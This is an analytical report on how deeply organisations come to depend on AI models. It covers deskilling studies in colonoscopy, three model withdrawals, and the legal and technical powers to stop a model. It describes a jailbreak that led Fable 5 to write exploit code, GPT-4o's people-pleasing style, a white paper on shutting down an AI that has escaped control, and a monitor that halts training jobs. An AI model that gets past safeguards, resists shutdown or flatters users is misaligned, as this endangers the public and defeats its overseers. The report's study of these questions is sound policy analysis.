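*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They looked at 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres and counted only colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months afterwards, when they were using AI for some patients, the rate in the 648 procedures they did without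 it was 22.4%.

A fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed between the two periods. The mix of patients may have changed, for example, which can greatly affect detection rates. In a later Norwegian trial, doctors found polyps in 55% of patients having check-ups after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 15% of those with inflammatory bowel disease. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for the differences they had recorded, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded ones. Similar clinics that did not adopt AI would have been a useful comparison. If their detection rates had fallen just as far in the same months, AI would be an unlikely cause.

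*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the Norwegian trial, which followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a simpler measure than adenoma detection because it doesn't require a laboratory test.

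| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last. They suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it.

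The trial is too small to establish this, though it would be good news for anyone planning a manual fallback. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last period. Because every doctor went through the periods in the same order, the trial can't fully separate the effect of AI from the effect of a year or two of extra practice.

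Learning with AI might improve later work. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report better results among doctors who had trained with it, though their study looked back at the records of only six people.

To measure skill loss properly, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months, then test them all without it. Randomly assigning patients isn't enough, because the same doctor may treat patients in both groups, and any change in the doctor's skill would affect both. Repeated tests after the AI was removed would also show how quickly skills return, which matters to a hospital deciding whether it can switch off a faulty system.

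The Polish and Norwegian studies both followed doctors who were still in their jobs, so neither tested what happens when a workplace, like the imagined letter-sorting department, no longer has enough people to do the work by hand.

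## Three attempts to withdraw a model in use

Tests can show what a new model gets wrong, but they can't show how long an organisation will take to stop using the old one, or who might try to prevent the change. Three withdrawals between August 2025 and October 2026 offer some evidence on both. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, restored it within days and retired it six months later. A US government order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their release. The Pentagon took just over seven months to remove Claude from its systems.

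### GPT-4o in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, by then 15 months old, from ChatGPT at the same time. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, pointed out that consumers got no notice period. An account lost the older models as soon as it received GPT-5, whether or not its user wanted the change, and existing conversations with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5 instead.

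Many users objected. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and track how much they used it. By 12 August it was available to all paying users. VentureBeat reported that a new setting also brought back GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o again. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o this quickly because it had kept running the model for software developers through its API.

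The protest doesn't show how much people depended on GPT-4o for their work, because people can also be attached to a model and miss it even when another does the same work equally well. A notice period helps a business that depends on a model by giving it time to test a successor and adapt its prompts, but it does much less for a person who is attached to the model.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 social media posts about the #Keep4o campaign for signs of attachment to the model and reliance on it for practical tasks. Attachment, such as a feeling of companionship, appeared in 402 posts (27%). Of these, 309 showed attachment alone and 93 also showed practical reliance. Other posts complained only of practical losses. One user called the removal of GPT-4o without notice "a huge blow to business", and some had put a lot of work into tuning the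 way they used it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) records similar differences among Japanese and English comments. One Japanese commenter had cried all morning over a lost friend, while an English-speaking one complained that the new model's performance was uneven.

A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), sorted about 57,400 posts from the campaign by theme. About 30% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, and nearly 10% concerned users' rights and the limits of a provider's power to change a model. Campaigners are not typical ChatGPT users, and one person can write hundreds of posts, so the studies show what the protesters cared about but not how many people would have had trouble working without GPT-4o.

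The attachment can also make user complaints less helpful to providers trying to correct their models. *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (The Decoder, 2026) describes GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style. OpenAI had rolled back an especially sycophantic version in April 2025, so some protesters were probably defending a milder form of a trait that the company considered a fault. Users who enjoy a fault are unlikely to report it, and may complain only when the provider removes it.

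OpenAI tried again in 2026. On 29 January it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming and preferred its conversational style. By then, according to the company, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day.

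That percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity among the people who could choose it. OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers, but the figure seems to cover all users. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying ones. On a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1% is also a few hundred thousand people.

Organisations had longer to prepare. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a customer sets up with its own instructions and files. That gave them nine weeks' notice instead of two. OpenAI has since made such extensions routine, and its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited transition period for organisations whose workflows rely on an older model. Developers who used GPT-4o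 through the API did not lose access in February.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o first from conversations that people started themselves, where it was least embedded, and then from tools that colleagues shared. It left the model for the time being in other companies' software, where a sudden removal could have broken products. How embedded the model was may not have been the only reason for this order, because API customers pay for each request, which covers some of the cost of keeping an old model running.

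### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government intervened three days after Anthropic released the two models. Both were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Amazon took its concerns to the administration, which ran its own tests.

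At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order took effect at once. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

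A restriction on some users became a shutdown for all of them because the company didn't know enough about who they were. A provider that can identify its users can make a narrower correction, though few people would want to show a passport before using a chatbot. Better records might not have prevented this shutdown. Axios reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised the models would have to go offline, he called the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who replied that taking them offline was the goal.

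Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak should not cause the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The company later reported that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If so, the shutdown removed little of the ability that worried the government. But the US official who spoke to Axios said that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, judged Anthropic's first changes to the safeguards inadequate.

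Fable 5 reached many people but had little time to become embedded. Most customers could go back to the model they had used the week before because Anthropic kept its older models running. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that companies with access to Mythos were using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). She regarded the suspension as the end of an early period of experimentation, and losing an experiment can be expensive but doesn't stop an existing service.

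A few customers may have depended on Fable 5 without knowing it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that some software adopts the latest model automatically. It advised companies to check the following places for requests that still went to a suspended model:

- model names and aliases, which are labels that can point to different versions over time
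- the rules that decide which model receives a request, including fallback settings
- suppliers' products that might send requests to the model on the company's behalf

A customer that had pinned its software to Opus 4.8 had nothing to repair, while one that always took the newest version could have lost its model after three days. The firm cautioned that moving work to another model might require a new review of data rules, commitments to customers and test results. A company may therefore be able to switch to a fallback within minutes but not be allowed to use it.

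On Sunday 14 June, two days after the order, more than a hundred executives from technology and security companies, including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to reverse it. They argued that the government had taken the best models away from the people who defend computer systems. Some may have come to rely on an earlier preview of Mythos, but they can't have built much around models released that week. They mostly wanted to keep an advantage they had just gained, so strong opposition to a withdrawal is not good evidence that a model is deeply embedded.

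Anthropic corrected the problem without replacing the model. It trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so customers got back a slightly less useful product.

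The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. Anthropic had turned the models off within hours, but restoring them took 19 days, largely because several agencies had to agree that the repair was good enough.

Parts of the NSA, one of the agencies that tested the repair, also lost access to Mythos 5 that month. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) connected this to a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, ongoing since the start of the year.

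### Claude at the Pentagon

Claude had been on the military's classified networks since late 2024, when Anthropic became the first AI company to get a model approved for them. Until early 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to run there. It had no control over weapons. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that the military had placed it on top of existing software and used it more like a chatbot than an agent acting alone.

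Staff nevertheless used Claude to search large datasets and write software, and developers had built their own agents with it, according to a Reuters investigation that Air Force Times carried in March 2026. Maven Smart System, a platform from the defence company Palantir that supports intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, included many prompts and workflows made with Claude Code. One person familiar with Maven expected Palantir to have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software.

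The dispute was about who should set limits on Claude's use. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". According to Fortune (2026), it argued that a supplier inserts itself into the chain of command and puts troops at risk when it restricts a critical capability. Amodei replied that the exceptions covered broad areas of use and gave Anthropic no role in operational decisions.

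On 27 February President Trump told the government to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk to national security (Michigan Public, *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026). The formal designation came in early March and gave the Pentagon and its contractors six months to stop using Claude.

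| Date in 2026 | Progress of the removal | In court |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban | |
| Early March | The six-month phase-out begins | Anthropic promises to sue |
| 8 June | The Pentagon is still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI | |
| 27 August | The six months are almost over | A California judge rules against the designation |
| 10 September | An official puts the move at about 90% complete | |
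| 25 September | | A Washington appeals court upholds the designation |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude | |

Finding and connecting a substitute was the quick part. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, and a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. (OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms but then added limits on surveillance after a backlash, so changing supplier didn't entirely end the argument about limits.)

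The rest of the work was slow because staff had to disconnect Claude from one system at a time, and each replacement needed security approval before it could enter a classified network. Kahn noted that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Joe Saunders, the chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) described officials as still testing alternatives three months after the designation. The process took far longer than the days or weeks one would expect if models were interchangeable, which fits what Sculley and colleagues wrote about the work that surrounds a model.

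The Pentagon also did not know everywhere Claude was being used. It ordered contractors, including major defence firms, to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic's products. A register like those European banks must keep would have provided some of this information in advance.

Some of the delay was deliberate. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, hoping for an agreement before the deadline. Others complied but thought the order wasteful. One official said people were going back to Excel for searches that Claude used to handle.

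A delay like this can be sensible for people who doubt that a withdrawal will last, even though their work is needed to complete it. Suppose that moving a team to another model takes 100 days of work, and that waiting until the last moment adds another 40. A team that moves now does 100 days of work. A team that waits does none if the ban ends in time and 140 days if it doesn't, so waiting takes less work on average whenever the chance of a reversal is above about 29%. OpenAI's retreat over GPT-4o had shown that a withdrawal could be reversed within a day or two, and in this case a judge did rule against the Pentagon shortly before the deadline.

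Smaller companies reacted faster. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* cites Alexander Harstrick, an investor in defence start-ups, who told CNBC within days of the ban that ten of his firm's companies had backed off using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. These companies and the slower organisations faced the same ban on the same model in the same week, which is the closest any of the three cases comes to a controlled comparison. The difference in speed suggests that the slower organisations had built more around Claude. But start-ups also have fewer systems to change and fewer people to persuade, and a company that depends on defence contracts has a strong reason to obey at once. Harstrick's companies had also only begun to replace Claude, so they may have taken months to finish.

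Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael had an interest in making the removal look easy, and outsiders can't check his account because the networks are classified.

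The 90% figure is also hard to interpret because Michael didn't say what he was counting. If he was counting workflows, the remaining tenth could include the most complicated ones. The figure also doesn't measure how well the replacements work, since a search that an analyst now does by hand in Excel counts as moved off Claude.

On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relayed the report and explained that the Pentagon had meant to finish by the end of August but ran late because Claude was in several systems. The delay was about five weeks. The removal took just over seven months from the announcement, well short of Saunders's 12 to 18 months.

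Saunders may have been too pessimistic, or the Pentagon may have sped up its approvals, since Vincent calls the migration "fast-tracked". If officials shortened the safety checks to meet a deadline, they learned less about the new models. Kahn had warned in March of a related danger, that people who have learned where Claude tends to go wrong may keep checking for its mistakes while its successor makes different ones.

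One official told Vincent that they paid for Claude privately and could do in 20 minutes at home what took four hours on government systems. Much of that gap came from restrictions on the military's own AI platform, which didn't let the official build agents or connect AI to an inbox. Even so, staff can keep using a model elsewhere after their employer removes it from its networks.

The lawsuits affected the removal less than one might expect. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process, according to press reports quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). But she also accepted that the military should have wide latitude to choose its suppliers, so winning the case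 did not oblige anyone to keep using Claude.

The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way by two votes to one. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic disagreed and was considering an appeal to the full court. In October, seventeen former officials from both parties urged the court to reconsider and warned that its ruling would threaten all defence contractors (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026).

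Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, worried that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. A provider's power to stop a model is usually a safeguard, but it is a threat to a customer that can't work without the model. The more an organisation depends on a model, the more reason it has to want the provider to lose that power.

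### How the withdrawals compare

| | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | OpenAI | The US government, with Anthropic cutting off all users to comply | Trump and Hegseth |
| Main reason | Newer models | A way around the safeguards | A dispute over limits on use |
| Time in use | 15 months in 2025, 21 in 2026 | Three days | About 15 months on classified networks |
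| What people had built around it | Habits, prompts and Custom GPTs | Experiments and perhaps some automatic connections | Workflows, agents and parts of Maven |
| Notice | None in 2025; 15 days in 2026, or nine weeks for organisations | None | Six months |
| Time to remove it | Immediate for each account in 2025; by the deadlines in 2026 | Hours | Just over seven months |
| Substitute | GPT-5 and its successors | Opus 4.8 and other older models | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and some manual work |
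| Who resisted | Subscribers | Anthropic and more than a hundred executives | Anthropic, staff and some contractors |
| What remained | Access through the API | Both models, restored after 19 days | Private use by staff, and the lawsuits |

The model with the most built around it took the longest to remove, as theories of embedding predict. Age alone doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-4o in August 2025 and Claude at the Pentagon in February 2026 had each been in use for about 15 months. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from an account instantly, and the user could carry on with GPT-5 in the same ChatGPT window, while replacing Claude in Maven required new software.

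Embedding also seems to have slowed replacement more than shutdown. Whoever runs a model can stop it quickly, as Anthropic did in June. The Pentagon could presumably have cut off Claude in March if it had been willing to lose the work Claude did. It allowed six months instead, at a time when Claude was supporting operations in the conflict with Iran, according to Reuters. The seven months therefore partly reflect how much disruption officials would accept.

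Other differences could produce the same pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic controlled the services they switched off, whereas the Pentagon needed action from Palantir, many other contractors and its own offices. The Pentagon's security approvals would have slowed the replacement of even a little-used model. Three cases can be ranked from fastest to slowest in six ways, so a factor with no effect on speed would still match the real order one time in six.

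The motives also differed, which affects how hard people try. OpenAI wanted to move customers to a newer product and could back down without losing much. The Pentagon wanted to be free of a supplier's conditions. It wasn't removing Claude for giving wrong answers, and many of its staff thought the model was excellent. If Claude had been misidentifying targets, the same staff might have dropped it in a week, or they might have kept it because they had nothing else ready, like the manager in the imagined letter-sorting department. The Fable 5 order was closer to correcting a fault, but the model was too new to show how being embedded would have affected its withdrawal.

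These three withdrawals are also well known because people fought over them. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, and three versions of GPT-5.1 a month later, with far less controversy. Routine retirements like these would better test whether embedding slows withdrawal. Providers already record which customers send requests to each model, so they could measure how long each customer keeps using an old model after receiving notice, and whether customers with more software built on it take longer to stop.

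## Who can order a stop, and whether the order would work

None of those three withdrawals relied on a law written for stopping an AI model. OpenAI made a product decision, the Commerce Department used export controls, and the Pentagon used its powers over military suppliers. Laws and company procedures show who may order a stop and how they have prepared for one, but not how people would behave in an emergency.

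### Six steps from monitoring to the power supply

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines whether American officials could shut down an AI system that had escaped its operators' control. It sets out six steps, the last of which, cutting the power, is the costliest and least precise.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
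|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | Developer, deployer | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks voluntarily and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | Nobody has a full list of its access |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the site | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses or is out of reach, and a court order takes time |
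| 5. Force others to cut the site's network connections | Network companies, internet exchanges, the data centre's landlord | There are many of them, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the site's grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the system uses computers abroad |

An uncooperative system could make any of these steps harder, but the later ones can also become necessary for ordinary commercial reasons. In the paper's main example, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, fine-tunes it and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build, but gives the developer no control over the fine-tuned copy or the machines. If the firm doesn't see the problem, the next people who could stop the model are a landlord, network companies and a utility, and they have no particular reason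 to know what it does.

The paper deliberately considers a moderately dangerous system at a known location. In a national catastrophe, officials might ignore the legal obstacles, and cutting power to one site would achieve little if the system were also running elsewhere.

### Why officials could not quickly cut the power

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity fast enough. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that grid rules were not written for cases where an industrial site must be disconnected urgently, or where a computing facility harms people thousands of miles away.

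Emergency powers over American electricity exist mostly to keep it flowing. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order companies to generate or transmit power in a shortage. A 2015 amendment also allows orders to protect the grid from attack. Those orders might cover an AI system attacking power stations, but probably not one attacking hospitals. Grid operators can cut power to some customers, but only to protect the grid.

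The physical means to disconnect a data centre may be in place before anyone has the legal authority to use them to stop an AI system. Under a 2025 Texas law, utilities must be able to cut off large new users, such as data centres, when power runs short. The AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* advises other local governments to write a similar right into their energy approvals, so that homes keep their supply in a heatwave. Neither measure would let anyone disconnect a data centre because of what its computers were doing.

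Even a lawful disconnection might not stop the computers. Data centres have batteries and generators for grid failures, and Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which sites kept running after losing their connection. Gottlieb, in *Data Centers and Outages*, describes a substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, in the summer of 2025, after which data centres ran on backup power for several days. A sudden disconnection can also endanger other customers, because removing demand can push voltage up, as the Iberian blackout showed. Gottlieb describes a line failure in Virginia in July 2024 that nearly caused a blackout when about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand left the grid at once.

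Officials would also have to find the right buildings. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could train one. If a model ran at 40 sites and officials had a 95% chance of stopping it at each, independently of the others, they would have only a 13% chance of stopping it at all 40. Stopping it at 38 would still prevent most of the harm from an ordinary fault, but would not be enough if the system had to stop completely.

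If the companies involved will not act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic way to force a stop, with cutting power from the grid as a weak fallback. A federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, sometimes within a day. But the government still needs a legal claim, evidence about the site and someone who will obey the order. An order against the data centre's operator has one clear advantage over an order against the utility, because the operator can turn off its own generators.

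### European powers to withdraw and recall

The European Union has written more of this into law. Its AI Act distinguishes between *withdrawal*, which stops further supply of an AI system, and *recall*, which takes it out of use where customers already have it. (The Pentagon's removal of Claude would be closer to a recall in this sense.)

| Who acts | What the Act requires or allows | Applies from |
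|---|---|---|
| The person overseeing a high-risk system | The system must let them interrupt it so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state" | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts |
| The provider of a high-risk system | Must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it on finding reason to think it breaks the Act, and must tell deployers | The same dates |
| A national market surveillance authority | Can order the correction, withdrawal or recall of a risky system that breaks the Act, within 15 working days at most | 2 August 2026 |
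| The European Commission | Can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it | 2 August 2026 |

High-risk systems include those that triage emergency patients and those that serve as safety components in the electricity supply. The first two duties in the table were due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products, but the EU postponed both dates. National authorities can already order a recall, but most of the requirements that a high-risk system might break don't apply yet.

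The procedure and its pace come from the law on defective products. A company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts, unless the matter is too urgent to wait. That is reasonable for a benefits model that flags the wrong age group, but far too slow for a system doing serious damage every hour. A recall also does little about downloaded weights, because the provider can only ask customers to delete them.

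The requirement for a "safe state" applies to the AI system but not the organisation around it. A program that sorts emergency patients could stop cleanly without corrupting any records and still leave a full waiting room with nobody ready to sort the patients by hand.

Britain has no equivalent law. In September 2026 its government rejected calls for an AI "kill switch", according to Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026).

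### American powers and bills

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. The government instead uses export controls and supply-chain designations, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes as "ad hoc legal contortions". In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal basis for June's order against Anthropic plausible but the facts unclear. His main complaint, as summarized in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), is that the government has enormous power over leading models and no coherent standard for when to use it.

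The order's legal basis is disputable because export law was written for a different kind of transaction. The law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, but Fable 5's users receive its answers, not its weights. The government could reply that a user might train an imitation on those answers. That probably isn't enough, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, because the regulations don't count theoretical access as a release. They also exclude a program's executable code, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Anthropic obeyed within hours, so the order worked without anyone having to settle the legal question.

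The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a power specifically for ordering a stop. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training and development used more than $100 million worth of computing. They would have to maintain the ability to stop the model's output, cut off particular users and shut the model down.

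The secretary of homeland security could order any of these actions after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The definition includes unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage, interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, and a loss of control, even if nobody has yet been harmed. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

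A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, which is about 15 days' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year from its model. A company that earns $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it might lose less by paying the penalty than by stopping. But the government could also sue to enforce the order.

The bill fits neither the June case nor the Brown paper's example well. In June, Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody had reported ten deaths or a model pursuing its own goals. The definition also excludes structured testing, so the secretary probably could not have used the bill to order that suspension. But the bill would leave export controls available for the next dispute. In the Brown example, the mid-sized firm would probably earn too little to be covered, and it is unclear whether the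 bill would require the developer to be able to stop a licensed copy on someone else's machines. The secretary could change the definitions by rule, which might close the gap.

*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two other bills in Congress. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have NIST write standards for controlling AI agents. The AI Emergency Button Act followed nine days later. Lieu and Moran's bill was still in committee in mid-September. Any of the three that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

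### What a 35-second stop covers

Companies can act on their own machines much faster than governments can. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model under training and sends Control Room the identifier of any job that should stop. When the job next requests computing to produce more output, the servers check its permission and refuse. The delay arises because the servers store permissions briefly instead of checking them afresh at every request.

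If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers reject every request it governs, which engineers call failing closed. This avoids what happened at FirstEnergy in 2003, when the alarm system failed and operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. But a fault in the control system then stops everything. OpenAI can accept that because Control Room covers research, but a hospital might not. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests building something similar into data-centre chips, which would stop unless a message from the authorities arrived every minute (Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*). With that design, a failure in the authorities' message system could cause a national outage.

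False alarms also cause less disruption in research. If a monitor checks a million jobs, of which ten are dangerous, it might catch nine of those and wrongly flag one in every thousand harmless jobs. It would raise about 1,009 alarms, fewer than 1% of them real. A laboratory can pause and review all 1,009 jobs. If each pause interrupted a service that thousands of people relied on, staff would soon want the monitor turned off.

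The 35 seconds also begin only after a person or monitoring program has decided to stop the job. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) reports that an earlier alert at OpenAI did not lead to the expected stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that since August the company has expected staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. That limit is about 50 times as long as the stop itself takes. In the faults of 2025 and 2026, companies took days or weeks to accept that something was wrong.

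OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking a model offline in its public services, which it considers adequate because those services are more centralised. Dealing with the effects on users is harder than taking the model offline, and nothing in OpenAI's account or the AI Kill Switch Act requires anyone to keep dependent services running. The bill would require the secretary only to consider, when writing the rules, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of moving dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Some sectors, such as EU banking, have their own continuity rules, but these bind the customer more than the model's provider.

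### The dispute over emergency powers

Companies have little incentive to stop a model that mostly endangers other people. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall that a local cut-off switch is probably "technically trivial" where a company controls the servers, but that shutting a system down disrupts the company's operations and puts it at a competitive disadvantage. A legal duty could change those incentives, and it would also make companies prepare in advance, which Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School considers essential. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a dedicated review agency with its own emergency powers, proper funding and safeguards against capture by the industry.

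The main objection is that a government could use such a power against a company it dislikes. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the June order came while Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court, and argues that the order amounted to compulsory model approval, which the president's own executive order had ruled out. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, adds that the American and British governments had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, and that the shutdown came within 24 hours of a complaint from another company.

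These are good reasons to distrust the June order but weaker reasons to oppose a new law, because the government acted without one. A statute with a defined trigger, a report to Congress and a route to the courts would be harder to abuse than export controls, provided it replaced them as the means of ordering a stop. The AI Kill Switch Act would not replace them, and the term "loss of control" is vague enough to give a hostile official some room to misuse the law. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) find that it is still unclear who would decide, what they would shut off and what would justify a shutdown.

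The other objection is that a stop would harm dependent services, and that harm grows as a model becomes more embedded. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $1 billion of harm unless someone stopped it, and stopping it would cost its users $50 million. A stop is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 5%. If organisations have built so much around the model that a stop would cost $400 million, the threshold rises to 40%. If most users have a tested fallback and a stop would cost only $10 million, it falls to 1%. Officials therefore need more evidence to stop an embedded model, even if their legal powers and the shutdown mechanism are the same, and gathering that evidence takes time. Fallbacks reduce the harm from a mistaken stop and let officials act sooner when the danger is real.

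### Who would pay if a hospital lost its model

Suppose 500 hospitals use the same model to sort incoming messages from patients. If somebody stops it, each hospital might need $10,000 of extra staff time a day, or $5 million a day in total, while the provider loses perhaps $200,000 a day in fees. The provider would bear less than 4% of the cost of stopping. It would probably also bear only a small part of the harm if the model kept running, so its own finances are a poor guide to whether it should stop the model.

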